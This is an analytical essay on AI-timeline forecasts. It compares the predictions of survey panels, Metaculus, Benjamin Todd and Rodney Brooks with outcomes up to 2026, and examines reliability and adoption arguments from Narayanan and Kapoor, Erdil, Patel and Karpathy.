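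The panel also forecast METR's time horizon at the 80% success rate, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On May 8, 18 days into the survey, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, close to both year-end forecasts, although Anthropic had built the model before the forecasters answered. In another 2026 report, the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

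### Dates that moved both ways

Surveys happen every year or two, but Metaculus members can change their forecasts at any time, so the site's dates change much faster in response to news. In 2020 its date for strong AGI was still several decades away. The date slipped from 2031 to 2033 during 2025. By July 26, 2026, more than three months before METR's report on Anthropic, it had moved back to October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters, reversing a little under half of the delay. The site's question on "weakly general" AI, which has easier tests, stood at August 2028 on the same day. Strong AGI on Metaculus requires a single system to pass a long adversarial Turing test and assemble a complicated model car, among other things, so the later date partly reflects expectations about robots.

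80,000 Hours attributes part of the 2025 delay to the computing power that reasoning models need. By its account, more than two thirds of the improvement in these models came from letting them think longer. Going from no thinking time to a minute was feasible, but the world doesn't have enough chips to go from one minute to 100 for ordinary use. Forecasters who had extended the trend concluded that some of the gain couldn't be repeated. Wiblin presented this explanation but wasn't confident in it, because AI companies have so far found something new to scale each time an old method reached its limits.

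Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, moved his forecast later for a different reason. The project's first model for *AI 2027* did not account for improvements getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Including this effect added one to two years. METR's report on Anthropic then led him to move his forecast earlier again. In November 2026, as quoted in Mother Jones, he wrote that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all".

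Outsiders could examine the reasons for both changes, at least in part. Kokotajlo also has a good record on capabilities. Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about AI up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well.

Forecasters who use evidence well should sometimes move their timelines later and sometimes earlier, though critics sometimes treat this as a sign of unreliability. A forecaster who expects that next year's news will probably shorten their timeline should shorten it now. In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date for AI that can do every task moved earlier each time, by 2, 12 and 5 years, even though a forecast date should normally drift later as time passes without the event. This pattern is consistent with slow updating, but there are only three changes, and ChatGPT caused much of the largest one.

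### How Todd scored the forecasters

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October. He used numerical forecasts from the LEAP panel, which he had joined in August 2025, his own published predictions, and looser statements by company leaders. He checked which side of the forecast each result fell on and, for his own forecasts, whether the result was inside the range he had given.

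| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most panelists: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |
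| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most panelists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two were already higher than most panelists'. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. His rule of thumb is that what a leader promised in six months took six to 18 months. By his own scoring, the outcomes of three forecasts fell within his range, and his other two forecasts underestimated progress.

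This comparison is a useful but incomplete check on accuracy. Todd scored his own forecasts, and two of the three he counted as successes, on METR's horizon and on revenue, were for the end of 2026 and so weren't final in October. The groups didn't all answer the same questions, and several questions were about benchmarks, where AI has improved fastest. Todd also notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right.

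Unlike most forecasters, he says what he got wrong. In early 2025, it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in some period, steady progress would later take it from 10% to nearly 20% in the same amount of time, rather than to 12%. Gains have to shrink again near 100%. He says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards.

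Forecasters did badly on mathematics. Todd reports that researchers in the December 2024 AI Impacts survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which mathematicians may need years to validate fully. A mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to produce a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, and according to Williams, others have since independently verified it. If either result stands, the researchers' median date was about 28 years too late.

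Experts disagreed about this more than the medians show. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that in 2025 a quarter of the LEAP experts gave an 81% chance of AI solving such a problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%.

### Why a group can lose on benchmarks and keep a distant date

A forecaster can be badly wrong about FrontierMath and hardly change her date for AGI, partly because AGI as LEAP defines it depends on the hardest occupation, while benchmarks measure easier ones. If a panelist thinks 20 independent obstacles stand in the way, each with a 95% chance of being gone by 2035, the chance that all of them are gone by then is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. Faster progress in mathematics might remove two of the 20, which would raise the chance only to 40%.

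The argument is weaker if the obstacles aren't independent. People with short timelines expect AI that can do AI research to overcome many of them at once, which would make progress in mathematics and coding much better evidence about the others. So the distant dates are consistent only for someone who doubts that research skill will carry over to other work. Williams thinks this skepticism is still defensible if it concerns the speed and scale of change, but that the record on capabilities favours people with short timelines.

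The groups have also revised their views. The institute has twice asked LEAP members to rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale from 1 to 10, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters who answered both times raised their average from 7.50 to 7.89, and experts from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters, who had underestimated AI more than the experts in the 2022 tournament, made the larger revision.

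The panel's forecasts of METR's horizon are harder to defend. To grow from 1.5 hours in April to 3.5 hours by December, the horizon would have to double about every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025. But Williams cites METR for a doubling every three to four months since 2024. At that rate, the 80% horizon would reach 6 to 10 hours by the end of the year, if it grew as fast as the 50% horizon. The panel was therefore forecasting a return to the older, slower trend, an error Todd partly made in 2025.

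The experts' next answer implies an even sharper slowdown. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 means one doubling every two and a half to three years. Companies could run out of chips and money, but 80,000 Hours argues that this will stop them from expanding their computing power at the current rate only after about 2032, too late to explain a slowdown that starts in January 2027. More likely, most panelists answered each question by feel and never compared the two. The superforecasters' median for the eight-hour horizon was 2028, which fits their other answer better.

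In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks, so past accuracy offers little help in deciding whose long-run forecasts to trust. Those questions covered much more than AI, and a test on AI alone might give a different result.

One tournament question about AGI asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Müller's co-author on the earlier poll, will say by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts' forecast by a factor of nine, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters' by a factor of only 1.09, which would do very little to resolve the dispute.

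## Rodney Brooks's dated predictions and yearly scorecard

Every January, Rodney Brooks reviews the dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel that he posted on his blog on January 1, 2018. People who answer surveys rarely have to explain their dates later. Brooks promised to review his every year until 2050, when he will be 95. He is a roboticist who used to direct MIT's computer science and AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He is now chief technology officer of Robust.AI, which makes warehouse robots.

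Brooks was mostly right about cars and robots, which often progressed even more slowly than he expected. Language models surprised him. In the closest cases, his verdict on a prediction depends on how he interprets a word or two.

### How the dates work

Brooks uses three kinds of date:

- NET ("no earlier than") 2028 means that the event won't happen before 2028.
- BY 2031 means that it will have happened by 2031.
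- NIML ("not in my lifetime") means that it won't happen before 2050.

Some predictions have both a NET and a BY date. In the first scorecard, Brooks (2019) began marking predictions green if he was right, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic. Each year he adds comments next to the original wording.

Brooks chose dates by asking how far along a technology was. He thought anything not yet shown even in a laboratory was a very long way off, while something similar to what was already in wide use might come fairly soon. He also allowed for slow adoption, citing IPv6, an internet addressing standard from 1996. By his own rules he would have expected it everywhere by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 its share of traffic ranged from under 2% to just over 20%, depending on the category.

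A NET prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the date, and an event won't happen early if nobody is working on it. Only six of Brooks's 32 predictions about cars, robots and AI have a BY date, and only one of those six, for robot hands, is about what a machine can do. He himself asked in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) whether he deserved credit for saying that self-parking garages and freeway lanes for driverless cars wouldn't come soon, when nobody was working on them.

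How much credit Brooks deserves depends on what other people expected. He published no probabilities, so the ones here are invented. Suppose car executives gave driverless taxis a 70% chance of arriving by 2021 and Brooks gave 10%. If the taxis don't arrive, that favours Brooks by a factor of 0.9/0.3 = 3. If both gave the garages a 5% chance, the absence of garages doesn't favour either side.

The table shows eight of his predictions, with his verdicts up to July 2026.

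| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's verdict | Independent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| First driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on hours and weather | NET 2022 | Right | Right. Waymo opened to the public in 2020, but in a suburb of Phoenix |
| Driverless taxis that go anywhere in at least part of a major US city | NET 2032 | Looks as if it came eight years early, but people help the cars | Too pessimistic |
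| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Right, called early | Very probably right |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open | The first date looks safe, the second doubtful |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | NET 2026 | Right | Right if four-legged robots don't count |
| Robot that carries a package from a vehicle into a house | Demonstration NET 2025, in use NET 2028 | Right, the second called early | Probably right |
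| Conversational agent with long-term context and no obvious repeated patterns | Demonstration NET 2023, in use 2025 | Too optimistic | Debatable |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Right: language models, in 2023 | Right about the date, doubtful on "beyond deep learning" |

### Driverless taxis

Brooks's clearest success was against the car industry. He keeps a list of 20 forecasts that its executives had made by 2017. Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that 18 of them had come due by the end of 2025 and none had come true. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee promised to eat all that existed at the end of that year, and there were none. In late 2025, Tesla still had an employee in the front seat when it carried paying passengers in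 Austin.

Waymo, which grew out of Google, did much better. By the end of 2025 it operated in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. In August 2025 its fleet was estimated at about 1,800 cars, 800 of them in San Francisco, and Brooks puts its annualised revenue at about $350 million. Amazon's Zoox ran a much smaller service in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. General Motors had closed a third company, Cruise, after a Cruise car dragged a person whom another vehicle had just hit.

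In July, Brooks (2026) wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that he expected Waymo to enter five more cities in 2026, as it planned, although it had pulled back from driving on freeways in May after several safety incidents. To prove him wrong about 50 cities, Waymo would then have to grow from ten to 50 during 2027, which is very unlikely. But if it kept doubling its cities every year, it would pass 50 in 2029, so his date may turn out to be only a little early.

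The argument is about Brooks's prediction for 2032. In January 2025 he commented that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted, eight years ahead of his date. But he objected that people were still helping the cars. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers earn about $20 for errands such as closing a door a passenger left open. Brooks calls his treatment of such cases "hemming and hawing".

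He is right that the cars need human help. During a power cut on December 20, 2025, stopped Waymos blocked intersections in San Francisco. Waymo explained that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals but sometimes asked a person to confirm what to do, and the requests piled up. Brooks's objection dates back to at least his 2019 scorecard, which required that no human be driving the car, "or even operating it remotely". He rejected Waymo's service in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, partly for this reason in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020), and again a year later.

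But a remote worker who answers a car's question isn't driving it. Brooks also applies the rule unevenly. In July 2026 he dropped it for the 50-city prediction and accepted services like Waymo's, because the world had "changed out from under" him. The 50-city prediction holds under either rule, but the 2032 prediction is wrong under the relaxed one.

Brooks has a better defence in his 2018 post, where he wrote that his milestones were about sustainable businesses. Waymo's revenue doesn't show that it makes a profit. He also complains that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely stops right at his house. Still, most people who read "a driverless taxi service in a major US city" in 2018 would have recognised it in San Francisco by the end of 2024.

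### Robot hands

In 2018 Brooks wrote that widely used robot hands hadn't improved in 40 years. He predicted that dexterous ones would become generally available no earlier than 2030 but by 2040, adding "(I hope!)".

By January 2026 Brooks saw real progress only in suction grippers, which had become better than any jointed hand at picking objects out of a jumbled pile. A soft suction cup bends to fit what it touches, so cameras may provide nearly all the information the robot needs to use it. A hand with fingers has to control forces continuously. Brooks thinks the companies that train humanoid robots are collecting the wrong data, because their methods mostly ignore force and inertia. He says their videos show slow pinch grips, and that when they demonstrate handling objects in person, someone controls the robot remotely.

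Brooks has a stake in this, since his company sells wheeled robots that compete with humanoids for customers and investors. But some humanoid makers agree with him. He quotes a Wall Street Journal article from December 2025 in which a senior executive at Agility Robotics says the company is still working out how to make a humanoid that does useful work. The modest results of Meta's V-JEPA 2 with unfamiliar objects are also consistent with his view. No published success rate shows how close the best jointed hands are to human ones.

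The 2030 date therefore looks safe. The 2040 date looks weaker, partly because Brooks predicted in March 2025 that the dexterity of robots in actual use would "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". If he is right, engineers would have at most four years after that to produce dexterous hands that anyone can buy. Both predictions can come true only if "dexterous" means something well short of human.

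The wording also matters for Brooks's prediction about a robot that can get around a home. He says nobody has demonstrated one that can handle clutter and even a single step. He excludes small four-legged robots because they are unsafe around children and can't do anything useful once they arrive, but the 2018 prediction required only that the robot could navigate. His stronger reason is that they can't open doors as a child can.

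### Language models and the next big thing

Brooks predicted in 2018 that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI, beyond deep learning (neural networks with many layers), would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He didn't name it, but said that somebody was already working on it and had published papers. In January 2024 he decided that large language models were the next big thing and had arrived on time. The key paper, on the transformer design behind them, dated from 2017.

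In January 2026, Brooks asked himself whether he had seen language models coming and answered "No and yes." He had foreseen that something would take over but had no idea it would be language models, and he called the date lucky. His answer is fair about the timing, but it leaves out his prediction's words "beyond deep learning", and language models are deep learning. Brooks describes them as built from the same simple units as earlier networks, in many more layers.

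Two of his earlier statements point in opposite directions:

- In January 2018 LeCun commented on the post that deep learning wasn't going away. Brooks replied that he meant only that the excitement would move to a new "poster child". By that standard ChatGPT qualifies easily.
- In January 2022, eleven months before ChatGPT, he listed transformers among the candidates and complained that all of them derived from deep learning. If that was all he got, he wrote, he would "probably have to give myself a bad grade".

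His January 2024 comment doesn't mention the bad grade. The 2018 reply deserves more weight, because he wrote it within days of the prediction, before anyone knew the outcome. But he had missed the importance of the technology he later took credit for predicting. Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, called GPT-3 one of the year's "overhyped stupidities", and a year later he wrote that language models were much less important than people imagined.

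He judged his predictions about conversation more harshly. In 2018 he expected an agent with long-term context to be in use by 2025. He now says this was too optimistic, because language models have no lasting memory of events beyond the text they are given. That is debatable, because since 2024 ChatGPT has been able to save notes about a user and use them in later conversations. He also granted in 2024 that ChatGPT doesn't fall into recognisable patterns, which many people who read a lot of chatbot prose would dispute.

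Brooks's most pessimistic remark about the field isn't in the tables. In the Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, Hiltzik (2024) quoted him warning that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, may be "just around the corner". By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion. Brooks said only "may" and gave no year, so he is not obliged to score the remark.

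### His dates for animal-like and human-like AI

None of these dates had changed by July 2026:

| Milestone | Date |
|---|---|
| An AI system with an ongoing existence, in which no day repeats another, at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 |
| A robot with any real idea of its own existence, or of people's existence as a six-year-old understands it | NIML |

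Brooks's dates don't show what he believes now, because his rules forbid him to change them. His current views appear in the comments, where he mostly says that things will take longer. The last row is the closest he comes to a date for human-level AI. In 2018 he added that the field was less than 1% of the way there, and admitted that he had made up the number.

Language models give little reason to change these dates, because even a system that did most office jobs would not be a robot and, on a sceptical reading, would not have "any real idea" of anything. The mouse prediction could be the first to cause a dispute. Brooks wrote in 2018 that he would need a whole new blog post to explain it, and someone may well claim before 2030 that an agent which runs for months and keeps its own notes has met it. One reader of the 2018 post had a similar worry about the dog prediction. He argued that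 the word "seems" lets developers take shortcuts, and that people might have pet-like experiences with robots within five years.

### Who marks the scorecard

One of Brooks's dates changed between scorecards. His original post and the next three scorecards dated the first driverless taxi service NET (no earlier than) 2022, but the tables since January 2022 have listed NET 2021. Brooks wrote in 2026 that he had never altered those columns, and the change was probably a copying error. The prediction was right with either date, though the earlier one was slightly safer. Readers can find the discrepancy because Brooks's old posts are still online, and few forecasters leave enough of a record for that.

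Brooks grades his own predictions, and nobody can overrule him when he decides that a remote helper disqualifies a taxi or that a four-legged robot doesn't count. Caplan also marked his own exams, but his opponent could appeal to Tabarrok. Self-grading makes no difference where an outside number settles the matter. Brooks predicted that electric cars wouldn't reach 30% of US sales before 2027, and some readers took offence at his pessimism. The share in 2025 was under 8.5%, and he now calls his own date "wildly optimistic".

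His five newer predictions, which run to January 2036, will be harder for others to score. One is that language models able to explain which data led to which outputs will be "key" to good products. Another is about "pathetic" robot hands, and Brooks has already said that hands could improve markedly and still deserve the word. Others could score that prediction if it specified a success rate on a fixed list of household objects.

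## Arguments that moved from ability to reliability and adoption

In 2018 Brooks added years to his dates because companies adopt new technology slowly, and Marcus has since shifted his criticism from examples such as plates of cookies to unreliable agents and unprofitable AI companies. By 2025 most of the careful arguments for long timelines were about reliability and adoption. The people making them accepted that language models could do many things earlier skeptics had ruled out, but doubted that the models could do them dependably and expected businesses to adjust slowly.

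Some of these authors were already making arguments about reliability and adoption before ChatGPT, and others moved their forecast dates a long way. Critics can still call the shift to these arguments a retreat to claims that are harder to test.

### Ability, reliability and adoption

Preparing one complicated tax return correctly would show that an AI agent can do it, but would not refute the claim that the agent gets too many returns wrong for an accountant to file them unread. A further argument, about diffusion, is that accountants would take years to change how they work even if the agent were dependable, because of liability, old software and clients' habits.

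Reliability and diffusion are connected. Suppose the agent gets a return right with probability *p*, and checking a return takes a fraction *c* of the time needed to prepare one. If the accountant redoes every wrong return from scratch, she spends *c* + (1 − *p*) of her old time and saves

$$p - c$$

An agent that is right 60% of the time saves a worker half her time if checking its output takes 10% as long as doing the task herself, and nothing if checking takes 60% as long. If checking takes 80% as long, raising the agent's success rate from 60% to 90% turns a loss into a saving of only 10%. Once the agent is reliable enough that she can stop checking, the saving jumps to nearly 100%. So models can improve for years while firms gain little from them, and the gains can still come suddenly later. People who argue from slow adoption don't always allow for that.

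### Toner on the meaning of "long"

In April 2025, Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote that "long" timelines had "gotten crazy short". By her account, before ChatGPT, people with short timelines thought extremely advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years, while their opponents saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30. One 2016 post argued over 8,500 words that the chance of such AI by 2036 was more than 10%. By 2025, according to the summary of her point in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, people with long timelines were the ones saying 10 or 20 years.

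Part of the change is just the passing of time. Someone who said 30 years in 2016 meant 2046, and someone who said 20 years in 2025 meant 2045, so a forecast ten years shorter moved the date by only one year. Other dates moved more. The AI Impacts date for machines that can do every task went from 2061 to 2042 over four surveys.

A reader of *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, which copied the opening of Toner's essay to the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that timelines had become short only among people in tech circles. Two months earlier, somebody had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them. They laughed, and one said "not in our lifetimes". The reader thought that the physicists might know too little about current AI, and that people in tech circles might know too little about physics.

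### Narayanan and Kapoor, from snake oil to normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, became widely known for a 2019 talk called *How to Recognize AI Snake Oil*. He said that AI was making fast, genuine progress at perception, such as recognising faces and transcribing speech. But he called it fundamentally dubious for predicting people's lives, for example whether a defendant will reoffend or a job applicant will do well. This second claim was about what AI can do, but it had little to do with language models. Nobody's future is very predictable by any method, so GPT-4's exam results don't count against his claim.

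In December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then his doctoral student, called it a "bullshit generator" that could still be amazingly useful. They thought it would help most where users could easily check the answer, or where the truth didn't matter, as in fiction. This is a reliability argument, which in the terms used above means that ChatGPT is worth using when *c* is small. In a 2024 post on scaling, they made a claim closer to Marcus's, that there was almost no chance scale alone would lead to AGI. That claim is now as hard to test as his.

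Their main statement came in April 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, set out an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. AI has its effects in stages, each with its own speed. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, and people and organisations then adopt the products and adapt to them.
2. Benchmarks measure methods. A high score on a bar exam says little about whether a law firm can use the model.
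3. In consequential areas such as medicine, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators change slowly.
4. The large economic effects will therefore take decades, even if the methods keep improving quickly.

Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, on the World Bank's website, give an example of the stages. Language models are a method, an AI code editor is a product, individuals who build simple apps with it are early adopters, and extreme personalisation of software would be adaptation. Narayanan and Kapoor don't use "normal" to mean minor, and also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

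Their evidence on adoption was an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. Todd put the share at 5.7% at the end of 2025, on a similar measure. The share had grown by at least 60% in 16 months but was still small.

It is hard to say what would refute the view of AI as normal technology. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in September 2025, calls this worldview "almost tautological". It also tells readers who accepted the thesis after GPT-5's disappointing release that they might not have understood it. This is consistent, because the thesis is about adoption and one weak model shouldn't strengthen it. But one strong model shouldn't count much against it either, so most AI news, which is about models, does little to test it.

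Narayanan and Kapoor's riskiest claim is probably that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts, which is the one-line summary of their May 2025 post. A jump in output or unemployment soon after a model's release would be strong evidence against it. In November 2025 they signed a joint statement with Kokotajlo and others, published in Asterisk, which says that strong AGI wouldn't be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it in the near future. So their disagreement with the AI Futures Project is more about whether such a system is coming soon than about what it would do.

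Scott Alexander had objected that individuals adopt AI without waiting for institutions, and that doctors were already asking chatbots about their patients. A year after the essay, a critic made many of the same points in *AI is not normal technology* and suggested that the essay stays popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't evidence against the essay. Alexander's objection is better because it shows that use can spread quickly, although the survey figures suggest that most of this use is shallow, and firms that haven't reorganised their work probably get little from it.

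Narayanan and Kapoor were already making the reliability argument in ChatGPT's first week, and the 2019 talk had separated what AI demonstrably does from what companies sell. They therefore didn't retreat to reliability and adoption after ChatGPT or GPT-4 beat their predictions. The 2025 essay adds a much broader forecast about the economy.

### Erdil's extrapolation from revenue

Ege Erdil's median forecast for the automation of remote work moved from about 2063 to about 2045 in a year and a half. In *AI Timelines*, a discussion from late 2023, he gave a median of 40 years until AI could do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote, while Cotra said 13 years and Kokotajlo 4. In April 2025, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) put full automation of remote work, a slightly stricter test, about 20 years away, with a 30% chance that it would happen within ten. Both forecasts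 are about work that AI can do, and he expects the wider economy to follow later. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, his median for US growth above 5% a year was 2055 to 2060.

He had been a researcher at Epoch AI. In the month the essay came out, he announced a company, Mechanize, with Barnett and Besiroglu, who had lost their 2022 bet on slow progress. Mechanize aims to automate all work, so he has no obvious business reason to say automation is far off.

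Erdil thinks that people with short timelines extrapolate a vague sense of how impressive AI is, and he prefers to extrapolate spending. He estimates that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for work that people could do remotely. Buyers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2024, so spending would have to grow 200-fold, or double 7.6 times, to match that. At one doubling a year, this would take seven or eight years.

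He doesn't expect that pace to last. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about ten times more slowly. His preferred curve has the growth rate fall by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, seven of them take

$$\sum_{k=0}^{6}\left(\frac{1}{0.7}\right)^{k} \approx 26 \text{ years}$$

Nvidia's actual revenue had grown linearly since early 2023. If that continued, each doubling would take twice as long as the last, and the same seven doublings would take 127 years. He considers that too pessimistic, because broad automation should eventually speed up the economy.

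The argument holds only if nothing speeds up progress before then. The usual candidate is AI that improves AI software. Erdil replies that a researcher's job is as messy as other remote work, so AI won't automate it much earlier, and that a laboratory with unlimited researchers would soon run short of chips for experiments. He admits that these arguments are "not very strong". He gives about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress will accelerate tenfold for several months while the stock of chips no more than doubles.

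He also expects AI labour to be expensive. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than 10 times faster at the research tasks agents do, and he thinks this advantage will keep shrinking as the tasks become more like ordinary work. 80,000 Hours reports that some agents cost about as much per hour as a human software engineer. But if cost limits adoption, cheaper chips will help, and he relies on them in his own 20-year forecast.

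By Cotra's and Todd's figures, the leading AI companies' revenue more than tripled between the end of 2025 and July 2026, so growth has so far sped up, whereas Erdil's curve has it slowing from the start. One fast year doesn't refute him, since he said he would be surprised if the industry's revenue kept doubling every year for eight years. METR's report on Anthropic also counts against him somewhat, because AI was already speeding up AI research there when remote work as a whole was nowhere near automated. The speed-up is still far from tenfold, and the shortage of chips he expects may yet stop it.

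### Patel and the saxophone

Dwarkesh Patel interviews many people who expect AGI within a few years. In June 2025, he explained that spending more than a hundred hours building language-model tools for his podcast had lengthened his own timelines (Patel, 2025). He asked models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, which are short tasks with text as both input and output, and rated the models five out of ten.

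He blamed the lack of continual learning, the ability to improve on the job. Users can teach a model only by rewriting its instructions, which he compared to teaching saxophone by sending each student away at the first wrong note and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. A model picks up his taste after a few paragraphs, but loses it when the session ends. Summaries of past sessions don't solve the problem, because they often leave out the reasons for decisions. He concluded that if AI progress stopped in 2025, fewer than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear, even after firms had collected data on every office task. An Anthropic researcher had told him that AI could automate all such work within five years even if progress stopped.

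Patel gave two dates at which he would take an even bet:

- 2028 for AI that does his small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week, including chasing people for receipts
- 2032 for AI that learns any white-collar job as quickly and easily as a person does

Both dates are near, and he acknowledges that a machine meeting the 2032 test would transform the economy. He also expects the yearly chance of AGI to drop after 2030, because developers can't keep increasing training compute more than fourfold each year. If AI still can't learn on the job by then, his view implies a much longer wait.

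Kokotajlo and Greenblatt, who both had short timelines, replied under the essay. Kokotajlo mostly agreed with the 2028 date, and said he expected AI to learn on the job by the end of 2028 because it would by then be accelerating AI research. Greenblatt doubted that the obstacle was a missing ability. In his view, reinforcement learning already resembles the way people learn from praise and mistakes, but models judge their own work badly and learn too little from each example, though they are improving at both. He added that most tasks have other bottlenecks, such as agents getting confused. Mowshowitz's objection in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* was about adoption. He wrote that once he has worked out how to make AI do something, he doesn't have to work it out again.

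By December 2025 Patel's view was more gradual. He expected companies to release something they would call continual learning in 2026, but thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). Developers were paying a supply chain of firms to train models on particular software, such as Excel. In the copy of the essay titled *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he argues that this spending is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't imminent if they won't.

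One reader replied that a model that practises on enough different tasks may learn how to learn. The reader suggested that laboratories could test this now by checking whether models with more of this training pick up unfamiliar tasks faster after release. If they do, spending on this training is a route to continual learning.

Patel's earlier record doesn't suggest that he retreated from a claim that models lacked ability. In December 2023 he gave a 70% chance that scaling, with better algorithms and chips, would reach AGI by 2040. In 2025 he was more impressed by reasoning models than most skeptics were, calling them "baby general intelligence" in the same essay, and his complaint began when he tried to use them.

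### Karpathy's decade of agents

Karpathy's case combines all three kinds of argument. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the industry was wrong to speak of a year of agents and should expect a decade of them. Willison (2025), in a piece of the same title, noted that Karpathy was using "agent" in an unusually demanding sense, something like an employee or intern one would hire. Such a worker needs to use a computer and remember what people tell it, and Karpathy said that existing agents "just don't work". He called the problems tractable but difficult. When asked why he chose ten years rather than one or fifty, he said he was averaging his experience of 15 years of AI predictions.

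Andrej Karpathy bases his argument about reliability on his time at Tesla, where he led work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022. A car drove itself in a demonstration in 1986, and he had a perfect ride in a Waymo car around 2014, but in 2025 he still didn't think the problem was solved. He attributes this to a "march of nines", in which getting from 90% reliability to 99% takes as much work as getting to 90% did, and so does each further nine. Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there.

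METR's formula for time horizons gives a similar rule. For tasks much shorter than a model's 50% horizon *H*, the chance of failure on a task of length *t* is roughly

$$\left(\frac{t}{H}\right)^{b}$$

The horizons METR published for Claude Mythos Preview, about 3 hours at 80% success and at least 16 at 50%, imply that *b* is at most about 0.85. Each extra nine then needs *H* to grow about 15-fold, or four doublings. An agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time would need four more nines to reach 99.999%. That takes about five years if the horizon doubles every four months, and about nine if it doubles every seven. METR didn't fit its curve to success rates that high, so this is only a rough guide. Still, Karpathy's decade is compatible with rapid exponential progress if employers need that many nines. Driving a car does require that many, but one may be enough for a first draft of some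 code.

Karpathy expects adoption to happen through "autonomy sliders" instead of sudden replacement. In a call centre, AI might take 80% of the calls while people handle the rest and supervise. He said he had looked for the effects of the computer and the iPhone in GDP figures and couldn't find either, and he expects AI to blend into 2% annual growth in the same way. Patel disagreed, arguing that a system that replaces a worker is extra labour and that growth has jumped before, from about 0.2% to 2% in the Industrial Revolution. Karpathy said he was willing to be convinced.

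He uses OpenAI's original definition of AGI, a system that does any economically valuable task at human level or better, and considers leaving out physical work a major concession. He guessed that knowledge work people can do from home makes up 10% to 20% of the economy. Erdil's figures for the United States give about 28%, since remote jobs earn 46% of wages and wages are around 60% of GDP. The difference matters little for the date of AGI but a good deal for the size of its effects.

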